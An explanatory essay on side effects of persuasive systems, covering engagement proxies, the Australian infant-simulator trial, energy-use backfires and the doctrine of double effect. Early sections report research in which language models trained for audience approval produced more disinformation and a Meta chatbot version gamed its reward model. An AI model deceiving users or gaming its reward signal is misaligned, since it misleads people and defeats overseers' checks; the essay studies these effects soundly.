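# Intended and unintended consequences of persuasive AI, and how to analyse both

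## Persuasive systems and the kinds of consequence they have

Persuasive technologies are interactive systems designed to change what their users think or do. Examples include a wristband that prompts its wearer to walk, a shopping site's chatbot and the feed of a social network. Such systems have the effects their makers want, and usually some others as well. El and Zou (2025) give a laboratory example in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, write social media posts about news articles, and trained it on whichever posts a simulated audience preferred. As intended, the audience came to prefer the trained model's posts to the untrained model's, in about 57.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. But the share of its posts that contained disinformation also rose, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, although its instructions were to stay truthful and the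 training did not reward falsehood as such.

Persuasion implies an aim. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, an early attempt to define the field, gives the example of a rainstorm, which may lead people to buy umbrellas but does not persuade them, because nobody intends that effect. On Fogg's account, computers have no intentions of their own either, and any intent comes from the people who create, distribute or adopt them.

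As well as having an aim, a persuasive system must respond to what its user does. A billboard has an advertiser's aim behind it, but it is a passive medium because it shows every driver the same picture whatever the driver does. One of Fogg's examples of a persuasive computer is a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the pulse of the person exercising leaves a set zone. An advertiser can inspect a whole billboard before it goes up, but the maker of a responsive system cannot check every course of events for side effects beforehand, because each user's is different.

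Williams (2017), in *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, objects that a definition based on intention risks including everything, because nearly all design has some intention behind it, even the moulded egg-holder in a refrigerator door. The objection is fair, but it matters more for borderline cases than for clear ones, such as a feed or a sales chatbot.

Makers of persuasive systems aim them at two different targets. Engagement-optimised systems are tuned to raise measured use, such as clicks, comments, time spent or return visits. Influence-oriented systems are tuned to change a particular belief or behaviour, such as a vote, a purchase or a health habit. An app for giving up smoking that holds someone's attention for an hour but leaves them smoking succeeds by the first standard and fails by the second. The two overlap in practice, since a shop may tune its app for visits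 because visits lead to purchases. Both can have the side effect that El and Zou found, an increase in misbehaviour such as disinformation. In their election task, where simulated voters chose between candidates' statements, a version of the model Llama-3.1-8B won about 55 per cent of contests after training, and disinformation in its statements rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. The models were small, the voters were simulated and the absolute rates were low, but the rate rose in nine of the ten pairings of model and misbehaviour that El and Zou examined.

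### How makers tune a system

What a company wants from a system is usually hard to measure right away. Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins, wants its users to keep coming back for months. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains that these returns are sparse, come late, and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. So engineers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal.

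It is hard to choose which user actions to train a system towards. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of two successive weeks. About 4 per cent of them then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving pins and exploring related pins on the day between these two periods predicted the change. Clicks also appeared to predict it, but once the team adjusted for how many pins each person had seen, people who clicked at more than their usual rate were less likely to make a lasting return. A team that had only counted clicks could have spent months training its system towards the wrong behaviour. Even the better proxies are only correlated with lasting return, and the team's statistical model was only moderately good at separating the people who became more active from those who did not.

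Once the engineers have a proxy, they turn it into a score. Pinterest's is a running total of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of what the user does at the first step after the recommendation, r₂ is the value at the second, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If a save is worth one point and γ is 0.9, a save at the first step adds 1 and a save at the third adds 0.81. The sum does not include whether the user had meant to spend the evening looking at kitchens.

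*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a similar procedure at Meta for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement but could not train on it directly, so annotators compared pairs of replies and marked the more engaging one. The team then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. Its score served as the reward signal, which is used in training to make a model more likely to produce highly scored responses. Before relying on a new version, the team ran an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Typically, the new and current models each received a tenth of the traffic, and the team compared a week's use. The team kept the version that scored higher and repeated the cycle.

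With version 12 of Meta's chatbot, a proxy improved while the goal it stood for got worse. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. But in the A/B test, the depth of engagement (how much people used the chatbots, among those who used them at all) fell by 2.9 per cent. Emoji use also rose sharply. Training had pushed the chatbot towards a kind of reply that the reward model scored unreliably, so the high score was an artefact.

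The A/B test detected this loss because it affected what the test counted, but many losses would not. Tuning selects versions by their scores, so a property that doesn't affect the score can drift in any direction unnoticed. If an unmeasured property raises the score, the problem is worse, because selection pushes that property steadily in one direction. In one of El and Zou's examples, a post inflated the number of deaths in a news story, which could win over an audience that couldn't check the figure. The only remedy is to measure the missing property separately. El and Zou had another model check the posts for harmful content, and Meta's team tracked a dozen measures of tone, format and needless refusals.

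### Four classes of outcome

Makers expect some of these changes and not others. Suppose a fitness app reminds an office worker to walk. The maker aims to get her to walk more, so that is the intended outcome. An effect is also intended if the maker aims at it only as a means. For example, if the app shows a wilting cartoon plant on days when she walks too little, the maker intends her to feel a little guilty. The reminders will also sometimes interrupt a meeting. These interruptions are a foreseen side effect, because the maker expects them but doesn't aim at them, and would be happy if they never happened.

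Now suppose she has a sprained ankle, and the app, which has no setting for injuries, sends her out walking anyway. This is a foreseeable side effect, because the maker did not expect it but could have with reasonable care, such as consulting a physiotherapist. If a branch falls from a sound-looking tree on one of her walks and breaks her wrist, that is an unforeseeable side effect, because reasonable care at the time would not have revealed it.

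Whether a consequence was foreseeable depends largely on how the event is described. Nobody could have known that this branch would hit this walker, but it was predictable that a million extra walks would bring some extra injuries. A maker who says the harm was unforeseeable may be talking only about the particular accident. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Now that Nie and colleagues have published what happened with version 12, the next team that trains too hard against a reward model can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

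"Unintended" and "unforeseen" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A consequence is intended if the maker is trying to bring it about, and foreseen if the maker believes it will happen. The interrupted meeting is unintended but foreseen. Less often, a consequence is intended but unforeseen, as when a charity offers a lifelong smoker an app that it expects to fail, and the smoker quits. Meta's chatbot is a real example of the more common case, an unintended but foreseen consequence. An early version scored 50.5 per cent on a test of hard mathematics problems, while the model it started from had scored 68 per cent. The team did not want that loss but knew it was a risk, and had mixed general training data back in to limit it. Philosophers disagree about whether knowingly causing a harm without aiming at it is less wrong than aiming at it.

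Side effects can also be good. When El and Zou trained Llama for engagement on social media, disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. *Persuasive Backfiring* (Stibe and Cugelman, 2016) sorts outcomes by whether the designer intended them and whether they serve the audience. An unintended but welcome change in behaviour is a "surprise behavior", an intended outcome that harms the audience is a "dark pattern", and an unintended harm is "backfiring". This use of "backfiring" is broader than the usual one, in which persuasion moves people in the opposite direction to the one intended. For example, when a questionnaire about drinking tells light drinkers that they drink less than average, some of them start drinking more.

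The scheme doesn't account for whether designers foresaw a harm. If a designer uses peer pressure to change a habit, knowing that this will lower some users' self-esteem, the scheme puts that harm in the same category as an accident nobody could have predicted. Stibe and Cugelman's cases, which they gathered by asking colleagues for examples, are still useful evidence of what can happen, though not of how often.

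### Whose aims count

So far "the maker" has meant one person with one set of aims, but real systems are seldom like that. Fogg distinguishes three sources of persuasive intent. Endogenous intent comes from the designer, as with a video game that teaches children good health habits. Exogenous intent comes from whoever gives the system to someone else, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become less chaotic. Autogenous intent comes from the users themselves, such as a dieter who buys a calorie counter.

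The same effect can belong to different classes for different people. Stibe and Cugelman mention students who used a screening tool for binge drinking to compete for the highest score. The extra drinking was a backfire for the tool's designers, but the students wanted high scores.

Whether a consequence counts as intended also depends on whose intentions are considered. Williams argues that a design takes on aims from the firm and the market around it, and that the designers may not see these aims or may even oppose them. A designer might want a feed to help people find recipes, while the company wants usage figures that will attract a buyer. If a user then loses an evening to scrolling, that is a side effect of the designer's plan but an intended outcome of the company's.

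Williams also points out that people can lose something to a persuasive system even when everyone's aims agree. Someone may want to learn guitar chords from an app, and succeed, but have had something better to do with the time. Williams calls such losses "behavioral externalities". Makers tend to measure the behaviour a system encourages and rarely measure what it displaces.

### Why people fail to see effects coming

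The classic account of why deliberate action has results that nobody expected is *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. He names five sources of these results, but does not cover side effects that were foreseen.

The first reason effects go unforeseen is ignorance. Nobody knows everything relevant to a decision, and because time and effort are limited, it would be foolish to wait until they did. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot is partly an example, because the reward model was unreliable on the kinds of replies it steered the training towards. If nobody could have acquired the missing knowledge with reasonable effort, the effect is truly unforeseeable.

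Error occurs when the actor has information but misjudges it, often because they habitually assume that what was true before will be true again. Stibe and Cugelman report a system that tracked patients' eyes as they read medical documents and treated a long gaze as a sign of difficulty. Patients with low health literacy read more slowly anyway, so the system continually offered them help. This annoyed them, and they understood less than patients in the comparison group.

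Merton calls the third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which the actor wants the immediate result so badly that they never consider other results. A feed team with a quarterly target for clicks is in this position. Wang and colleagues warn that tuning for immediate engagement alone can hurt long-term value, and cite earlier work arguing that feedback from short-term signals may make recommendations more alike and lead users to return less often. Effects that a team misses this way are mostly foreseeable, because the team could have looked for them.

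Basic values can also keep people from considering consequences, because those who act from duty may not ask what will follow. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic, whose insistence on hard work and thrift produced wealth that then eroded the austerity. A charity's app that prompts people to give, because giving is right, could have a similar problem. Stibe and Cugelman cite research in which people who had just donated seemed to feel licensed to behave less well, and showed less intention to be environmentally friendly.

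The last source is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that people respond to in ways that make it less likely to come true. Merton thought that when Marx predicted growing misery among workers, he helped to spur the labour organisation that slowed it. Similarly, if a campaign's messaging system tells supporters that their candidate is certain to win, some of them may stay at home. Persuasive systems are especially prone to this because they deliver their forecasts to the people whose behaviour the forecasts concern.

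## The infant simulator and the first ethical framework for persuasive technology

*Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) set out the first ethical principles specifically for persuasive technology. Under these principles, whether makers are to blame for harm they did not intend depends on whether they should have foreseen it. One example was a doll that cries like a baby, which schools lend to teenagers to discourage early parenthood. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander warned that a pupil might enjoy looking after the doll and want a child sooner. Seventeen years later, researchers in Australia reported that girls on a programme built around such a doll were more likely to become pregnant than girls who had ordinary health lessons.

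### Motivations, methods and outcomes

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, who both worked at Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab, judge an act of persuasion by its motivations, methods and outcomes. They distinguish motivation from intent with an example in which three people try to persuade a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One cares about the stranger's quality of life, another wants more income for the family farm, and the third secretly hopes that the stranger will eat a bad fruit and fall ill. All three have the same intent, but the concern for the stranger is admirable, the malice is not, and the commercial motive lies in between. Methods must be judged separately, because even a well-meaning persuader does wrong by playing on exaggerated fears.

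Like Fogg, they hold that computers have no intentions of their own, so a device that carries out persuasive methods is not to blame for the results. If a gambler loses his savings at a slot machine, the responsibility lies with the people who made and bought the machine, and with the gambler, who chose to play.

To deal with unintended outcomes, they suppose that the stranger eats a kumquat, turns out to be severely allergic, and dies. Few people have this allergy, so they do not hold the persuader responsible. If the allergy were common, the persuader would have to answer for the death. A flow chart in their article extends this reasoning to other outcomes, and gives these verdicts on the designer:

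| Outcome | If ethical | If unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The middle row covers both foreseen and foreseeable side effects. A designer who knew about a harm and released the product anyway gets the same verdict as one who carelessly failed to notice it. Designers also get no credit for good side effects, even predictable ones. The words "ethical" and "unethical" are awkward here, since an allergic reaction is bad but not unethical, though the meaning is clear enough.

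The article condenses all this into eight principles. The intended outcome and the motivation must be ones that would be acceptable in persuasion without the technology. Makers must "consider, contend with, and assume responsibility for" every reasonably predictable outcome. They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own, and look closely at any device that passes personal information to someone else. For example, a sink that reports to a restaurant owner which employees washed their hands raises more concerns than one that scolds a child for leaving the tap running.

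The principle of accuracy forbids misinforming users, even for their own good. Bathroom scales that understate a teenage girl's weight to try to prevent an eating disorder would violate it. Makers should also disclose their motivations, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Under the "golden rule", makers should never persuade people of anything they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander allow exceptions, such as a father who smokes a pack a day and designs something to make his son quit. They treat the principles as risk factors, so the more of them a design violates, the more likely it is to be unethical.

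### The doll in Western Australian schools

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander saw two ways that bringing a simulated baby into a pupil's real life could go wrong. The doll might cry on the night before the SAT, an American college admissions test, and spoil the pupil's chances. Or the pupil might like carrying a baby around and decide to have one right away. They called both outcomes "certainly reasonably predictable" and suggested fitting an emergency off switch or having a teacher check that the doll was conveying the right message.

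Health services in Western Australia began using such dolls in 1997, in a programme called Virtual Infant Parenting. They had adapted it from Baby Think It Over, an American programme owned by Realityworks, which makes the dolls. Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues (2010) describe the Australian programme in *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program*. The doll weighed about three kilograms and cried on a schedule modelled on a six-week-old baby's. Each girl wore a bracelet that identified her to the doll, and had to feed, rock, burp or change it until it stopped crying. She kept it for 64 hours, from Friday afternoon to Monday morning. School nurses also taught four 40-minute sessions on subjects such as contraception and health in pregnancy, and showed a film in which teenage mothers talked about their lives.

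The team tested the programme with a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, in this case schools, by chance. If they had assigned girls individually, those without dolls might have encountered them at friends' sleepovers, as seems to have happened in earlier pilots. Of 66 eligible schools in Perth, 57 took part, with 28 randomly assigned to the programme and 29 to the standard health lessons. Between 2003 and 2006 the team enrolled 1,267 girls in the programme schools and 1,567 in the control schools, all aged 13 to 15, and followed them to the age of 20 through hospital and abortion clinic records.

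Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues published the results in 2016 in *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*. In the programme group, 97 girls (8 per cent) had at least one birth, against 67 (4 per cent) in the control group. The first recorded pregnancy ended in abortion for another 113 girls (9 per cent) in the programme group and 101 (6 per cent) in the control group. Altogether, about 17 per cent of the programme group and 11 per cent of the control group became pregnant. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the team estimated that girls in the programme were 1.36 times as likely to become pregnant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67). An analysis that took account of when the pregnancies happened gave almost the same figure, 1.35. Among girls who became pregnant, those in the programme were somewhat less likely to have an abortion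 (53.8 against 60.1 per cent, according to The Conversation).

### How far to trust the trial

The team randomly chose which schools got the dolls, but it recruited the girls afterwards, so each girl knew whether she would get a doll when she decided whether to take part. In the programme schools, 58 per cent of the girls approached joined, compared with 45 per cent in the control schools, and the team acknowledged that the doll was an incentive.

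Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson (2019), in *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials*, use this trial as an example of how such recruitment can go wrong. They compared the two groups on ten characteristics at the start of the trial and found statistically significant differences in six, five of them too large to attribute to chance. Girls in the control group tended to come from better-off families, were more likely to live with both parents, and were less likely to have looked after a baby. These girls would probably have had fewer pregnancies than the intervention group even if no school had used the dolls.

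The trial's team knew about the imbalance and adjusted for it. According to The Lancet's press release, *Baby simulator programme may make teenage girls more, not less, likely* (2016), the adjustment had no effect on the findings. Their direction stayed the same, but the ratio was about 1.55 in the raw figures and 1.36 after adjustment. Adjustment also accounts only for characteristics that researchers have measured. The protocol's list included family type, sexual experience, smoking and plans for university, but not how much a girl wanted a baby. A girl who loves babies may be keener than her classmates to take a doll home, and also more likely to have a child early whether or not she takes one.

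The protocol contains another reason for caution. The team had used official figures for girls of the same age and postcode to predict that 16.8 per cent of the control group would become pregnant. The programme group's rate was almost exactly that, while the control group's was far lower. Pregnancy rates may have changed in the meantime, but the same pattern would also appear if the control schools had recruited unusually low-risk girls.

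The trial is fairly strong evidence that the programme did not achieve the 25 per cent reduction the trial was designed to detect. It is weaker evidence that the programme caused extra pregnancies, and it cannot separate the effect of the doll from that of the lessons and the film. Intagliata reports in *Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program Actually Promotes It* that the doll's maker said the researchers had not delivered the educational part properly. Brinkman disagreed and suggested that the programme itself might be flawed.

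### Was the harm reasonably predictable?

If the programme did cause extra pregnancies, most of the framework still gives little reason to blame the people behind it. The health services had a good motivation, which was to spare girls and their children the burdens of early parenthood. Realityworks also wanted to sell dolls, at up to about 1,800 Australian dollars each with accessories, a motive like that of the family farm. Later pregnancy was an acceptable goal in Perth, although Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander point out that a culture that values early marriage and frequent childbirth might reject it. The girls and their parents had agreed to take part, and the crying was realistic.

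Privacy needs more thought, because the doll recorded how long it cried, how often its head fell back and whether anyone shook it, and on Monday the nurse printed the record and discussed it with the girl. Under the 1999 principles, a device that reports on its user this way needs close scrutiny. But a breach of privacy would not explain a rise in pregnancies, so the verdict on that harm depends on whether the makers could reasonably have predicted it.

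There is some evidence that they could. Brinkman told Salon, in *Baby dolls aren't birth control* (2016), that many of the teenagers became attached to their dolls, much as the 1999 article had warned. She also suggested to The Conversation that the girls had enjoyed support and attention from their families and gained a false sense of confidence. Barclay (2016), in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies*, mentions another explanation, which the team took from earlier studies, that some girls may have thought a real baby would be easier to look after than the doll.

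That idea had been in print since before the trial began. Kralewski and Stevens-Simon (2000), in *Does mothering a doll change teens' thoughts about pregnancy?*, gave the doll to 109 American schoolgirls for three days and two nights. Only 32 of them thought caring for a real baby would be like caring for the doll. The girls who found the doll harder than they expected were more likely to think their own baby would be easier. This undermines the theory behind the doll, which is that hardship deters. Before the experiment 13 of the girls wanted to be teenage parents, and afterwards 16 did. The increase is too small to mean much, but there was no sign of deterrence.

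Other evidence was more encouraging. In questionnaires after a 1997 pilot with 300 girls, participants were enthusiastic about the programme and inclined to delay pregnancy. A doctoral thesis from 2000 followed 221 American pupils for several years and concluded that the doll had delayed pregnancies by up to a year. Brinkman told Intagliata that her team had expected either a benefit or no difference, and "hadn't expected that it would do the opposite". They had planned the size of the trial around a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction, and would have counted an increase simply as a failure. Their protocol describes the doll as persuasive technology and cites Fogg, but not the 1999 article that contained the warning.

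A warning in print does not make a harm foreseeable to every later maker. If it did, almost every harm would count as foreseeable, because someone has usually imagined it. The 1999 warning was about how an individual pupil might react. Even if some girls enjoyed the doll, there would still be fewer pregnancies overall if many more found it exhausting. In 2003 a maker could have predicted that the doll would make motherhood more attractive to some girls, but nothing then in print showed that this effect would outweigh the deterrent one.

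But the warning did give makers a reason to check, because the possible harm was serious, the mechanism was plausible, and a first check would have required little more than asking girls, before and after, whether they wanted a baby soon. A maker who had read the warning and did not check would be hard to excuse. One who had never read it may still be to blame for not knowing, depending on whether they could reasonably have been expected to read it. A school nurse in Perth could hardly be expected to follow a computing magazine, but a company whose product is based on a theory of persuasion had more reason to read about persuasive technology and more money to test its product.

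Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's suggested safeguard might not have helped much, because the Perth programme already had adult oversight. A nurse met with each group on Monday morning, went through the records and talked about contraception. The girls also received a certificate of achievement, which may have made the weekend feel like a success.

Since 2016, makers of the dolls have been able to read a trial that measured pregnancies as an outcome. The dolls still have advocates. In *Implications for school nurses using simulator dolls to manage unplanned teen pregnancy*, Hussain, Jomeen and colleagues (2019) list learning to delay sexual relations among the benefits to teenagers, but note that long-term use has had little evaluation. Given the trial's weaknesses, a maker could reasonably doubt that the doll causes pregnancies, but could no longer call the possibility unforeseeable.

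### A backfire that researchers predicted

In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) measured a possible side effect of persuading households to save electricity, and tested a remedy. They hung messages on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, telling each household how much electricity it had been using and how much the average home in the neighbourhood used, with some tips for saving. The researchers expected high users to cut their use towards the average and low users to increase theirs. For half of the households, they added a hand-drawn face, smiling if the household had used less than average and frowning if it had used more. They hoped that the approval shown by the smile would keep low users from increasing their use.

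The results were close to what they had predicted. Among households that received the comparison without a face, high users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, from 21.47 to 20.25, while low users increased theirs by 0.89, from 10.38 to 11.27. Among those that also received the face, low users' consumption rose by only 0.24, which was not statistically significant, and high users' fell by 1.72.

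Every household was told the average, so there was no untreated group. Homes that use unusually little in one fortnight tend to use more in the next, even without any message. The best check on this is to compare low users who received the smile with those who did not, because the researchers had allocated them at random. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between them in the first week, 0.65 kilowatt-hours a day, could easily be chance. Over the next three weeks it widened to 0.88, which is somewhat harder to attribute to chance.

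If the estimates are right, the backfire almost cancelled the benefit. In the group without faces, 64 high users saved about 78 kilowatt-hours a day between them, and 79 low users added about 70. Schultz and colleagues point out that the overall effect of such a campaign depends on how many people start on each side of the average. If p is the share of households above it, the average change per household is

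Δ = −1.22p + 0.89(1 − p)

and this is zero when p is about 0.42. In San Marcos p was 0.45. In a neighbourhood where a few very heavy users pulled the average up, so that only a third of homes were above it, the same message would have increased total consumption.

The remedy spread widely. Schultz and colleagues' 2018 *Reprise* of the article describes how the company Opower built home energy reports on the same comparison, with a sign of approval included. The reports reached more than 60 million households. Opower compared many of these with randomly chosen households that received no report, and average savings ranged from 2 to 5 per cent. But the economists Costa and Kahn later analysed Opower's data and found another backfire, which the smiling face had not been designed to prevent. Politically conservative households that used more than the norm, gave nothing to environmental groups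 and did not pay for renewable energy used more electricity after receiving the reports. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these households saw conservation as something other people did and wanted to distance themselves from it.

After 2007, a utility that sent customers only the comparison could not plausibly call increased energy use among low users unforeseeable. The 1999 warning about the doll described a possible reaction, but the energy experiment also identified who would react that way, estimated how strongly, and tested a cheap way to prevent it.

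### A classification of backfires

Makers rarely get such a precise warning of harm, but they can at least learn how similar systems have failed. Stibe and Cugelman received 47 accounts of failed attempts to change behaviour, kept the 30 that showed an unintended negative outcome, and sorted them into twelve types in six clusters. They then rated each cluster for likelihood and severity.

| Cluster | Likelihood and severity | Types | Example |
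|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | Low, minor | Superficializing | An app copies the points and badges of a game, which then distract users from its purpose |
| Fineprint fallacy | High, minor | Overemphasizing | A "low fat" label draws attention away from the sugar |
| Personality responses | High, minor | Defiance arousing, self-licensing | Drink-drivers reject a shaming advertisement that clashes with how they see themselves |
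| Credibility damage | Low, major | Self-discrediting, message hijacking | The public turns a frightening anti-drugs advertisement into a joke |
| Poor judgment | High, major | Mistailoring, mistargeting, misdiagnosing, misanticipating | Adults hurt their backs on a water pump designed as a children's roundabout |
| Social psychology | High, major | Anti-modeling, reverse norming | Posters about how much litter people drop make littering look normal |

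They classify the energy experiment as mistailoring, because the low users received a message suited to high users. The doll might belong under anti-modeling, which covers interventions that expose people to the temptation they are supposed to resist. The likelihood ratings are the authors' own judgement. The table is more useful as a checklist, since a maker can ask whether each kind of failure could happen to their own product.

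Stibe and Cugelman also suspect that many backfires are never published, because the people responsible are embarrassed or afraid of losing their funding. If so, later makers can more easily call the same harm unforeseeable, since the earlier failures went unreported.

### Gaps in the framework

The 1999 framework's treatment of side effects depends on the words "reasonably predictable", which Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander never define. They say only that prediction "requires significant user testing and holistic forward thinking", which leaves unclear how much testing is enough. Questionnaires soon after the weekend with the doll gave encouraging answers, but it took more than a decade to enrol the Perth girls, follow them to the age of 20 and publish the results. Nobody could expect a single school to run such a study before borrowing a doll. It is more reasonable to expect one from an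 industry whose programmes, according to The Lancet, were reportedly in use in 89 countries.

The kumquat example treats an allergic reaction as unpredictable because it is rare. That reasoning works for one persuader and one stranger, but it works badly for a system with many users, as with the fitness app's million extra walks. If an app persuaded ten million people to eat kumquats, even a one-in-a-million allergy would affect about ten of them.

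The people at risk are often also an identifiable group. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, imagines a young woman with exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off calories, who uses the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. The app's rewards and comparisons with other users may motivate a healthy dieter but could worsen her illness. Jacobs cites research finding that many people with eating disorders use the app and that it is perceived as contributing to their symptoms. A designer who consulted an eating disorder clinic would probably predict this harm, but one who thought only about the typical user would not. The framework does not specify which designer's foresight sets the standard.

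It also does not explain how to weigh a predicted harm against the intended good. Under the flow chart, a designer is at fault for any bad outcome that was reasonably predictable, whatever good came with it. The chart does not distinguish between a tired pupil doing badly in a test and a pupil having a baby at sixteen. Taken literally, it would also put a utility at fault if the utility expected its reports to save a lot of electricity overall but slightly raise consumption in a few homes. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander probably did not mean this. They base their principles on rule utilitarianism, which favours the rules that do most good when people always follow them, and "contend with" could mean reducing a harm as far as is practical. But only the disclosure principle explicitly allows a trade-off, letting makers withhold information for the sake of an ethical goal.

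Adding up gains and losses would not be enough either. Without the faces, the San Marcos messages saved about 8 kilowatt-hours a day overall, but bills rose for the households that had been using the least electricity.

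## Whether an unintended harm is less wrong than an intended one

Under the 1999 framework, a designer who aims at a harm, one who expects it and one who carelessly overlooks it are equally at fault. Many people would judge the three differently. In ethics, the doctrine of double effect holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible where aiming at the same harm is not. Philosophers trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may strike an attacker to save their own life, even if the blow kills, provided they do not intend the death and use no more force than they need.

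The standard modern illustration compares two wartime bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that some civilians who live nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians on purpose, to frighten the enemy into surrender. Most people think tactical bombing can be permissible but terror bombing cannot.

### The conditions, and two apps

Joseph Mangan's version of the doctrine, from 1949, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. It has four conditions:

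1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The person has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require people to keep the harm as small as they can and to look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that they must be willing to take on some risk, or give up some of the benefit, to do so.

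Suppose two apps have a million users each, and about 10,000 people on each use it compulsively, losing sleep and neglecting their work. One is a puzzle app funded by advertisements. Its makers know that compulsive players see the most advertisements, and they tune the app to produce more such players. The other is a language app that sells yearly subscriptions. It counts how many days in a row each learner has practised, and its makers expect a few learners to become obsessed with keeping the count going.

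Publishing a game or a language course is harmless in itself, so both apps meet the first condition. The puzzle app fails the next two because its makers want the compulsion as a means of selling advertisements. They may regret this, but the doctrine treats means and ends alike. The language app passes them if the learning comes from the practice and not from the obsession. If the compulsive users kept using each app but slept properly and stopped whenever they liked, the puzzle app's makers would lose revenue, while the language app's makers would lose nothing.

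The same check may show that part of a well-meant design fails. If the counter brings learners back by making them anxious about losing their streak, the makers intend the anxiety, just as the maker of the fitness app with the wilting plant intends a little guilt. We therefore have to apply the doctrine to each effect separately.

The language app's makers also can't justify the compulsion just by calling it a side effect. A doctor who treated kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine might not intend the patient's death, but that would not justify the treatment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The makers have to show that the benefit to learners is worth the harm to 10,000 people, and that they could not provide most of that benefit with less harm. If they could let learners miss a day without losing their streak, and refuse to, they don't meet the doctrine's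 conditions, however good their aims are.

Philosophers disagree about how to weigh the gain against the harm. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that adding up benefits and losses is usually impossible, because goods such as health and knowledge have no common measure. Moschella asks instead whether accepting the harm would be fair to the people who suffer it. For example, if a general would not bomb a minor munitions factory in a crowded city when captured soldiers from the general's own side lived next door, it is unfair to bomb it when the neighbours are enemy civilians. The same question applies to the San Marcos energy messages, which saved some households money and raised costs for others.

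Moschella also accepts that causing a side effect can be as bad as intending a harm. Alan burns down a building for money, knowing that someone inside will die. Bobby burns one down because a client is paying him to kill the person inside. Both regret the death, and Moschella considers them equally culpable, since Alan's fee could not justify the death. So even defenders of the doctrine claim only that an unintended harm is sometimes permissible when the intended harm would not be, not that it is always less wrong.

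### How finely a maker may describe an aim

The puzzle app's makers could reply that they never wanted compulsion, only long hours of play, and that they would be just as pleased if people could play until four in the morning and wake refreshed. On this description, the lost sleep is a side effect, and the app may meet the conditions it seemed to fail.

The problem of closeness is the difficulty of saying how close a harm must be to someone's aim before it counts as part of that aim. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) discusses two well-known examples. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber does not strictly need the civilians to be dead, only to seem dead until the war is over. Philippa Foot imagined cavers with a stick of dynamite, trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. She thought it would be ridiculous for them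 to say that they meant only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect, but she admitted that the required closeness is hard to specify.

A defender of the doctrine of double effect could rule that any harm so closely tied to the aim counts as intended. McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) shows a problem with this rule. Suppose a woman's only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends only to stop him. But killing the attacker is about as close to stopping him as killing civilians is to making them seem dead, so a rule that counts the bomber as intending to kill may well count her as intending it too. Without any such rule, hardly anyone would count as intending harm, because very few plans strictly require that somebody suffer.

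The problem is acute for systems optimised for engagement, whose makers aim at a proxy such as time spent. Time spent is not in itself a harm, so on the narrowest description of its aims, a company that optimises for it never intends to harm anyone.

Warren Quinn, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether an agent deliberately involves someone in something, in order to get what the agent wants through that involvement, and harms them by doing so. Quinn calls this direct agency. The terror bomber needs to hit civilians with the explosion and does so deliberately, so the bombing is direct agency whether the bomber wants them dead or only apparently dead. The tactical bomber needs nothing from the civilians, so harming them is not direct agency. Direct agency is not always wrong, but it needs a stronger justification, because it presumes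 "that the victim is available for one's purposes".

The puzzle app's makers are harder to defend under this version of the doctrine, because they deliberately get people to play for hours, they profit from those hours, and the hours do the harm. But this version also counts against the language app's makers, who deliberately get people to practise every day and need them to. Persuasion works through the person it targets, so when a persuasive system harms its own users, direct agency will usually be involved. Harm to a bystander, such as a husband kept awake by his wife's practising, would still be a side effect.

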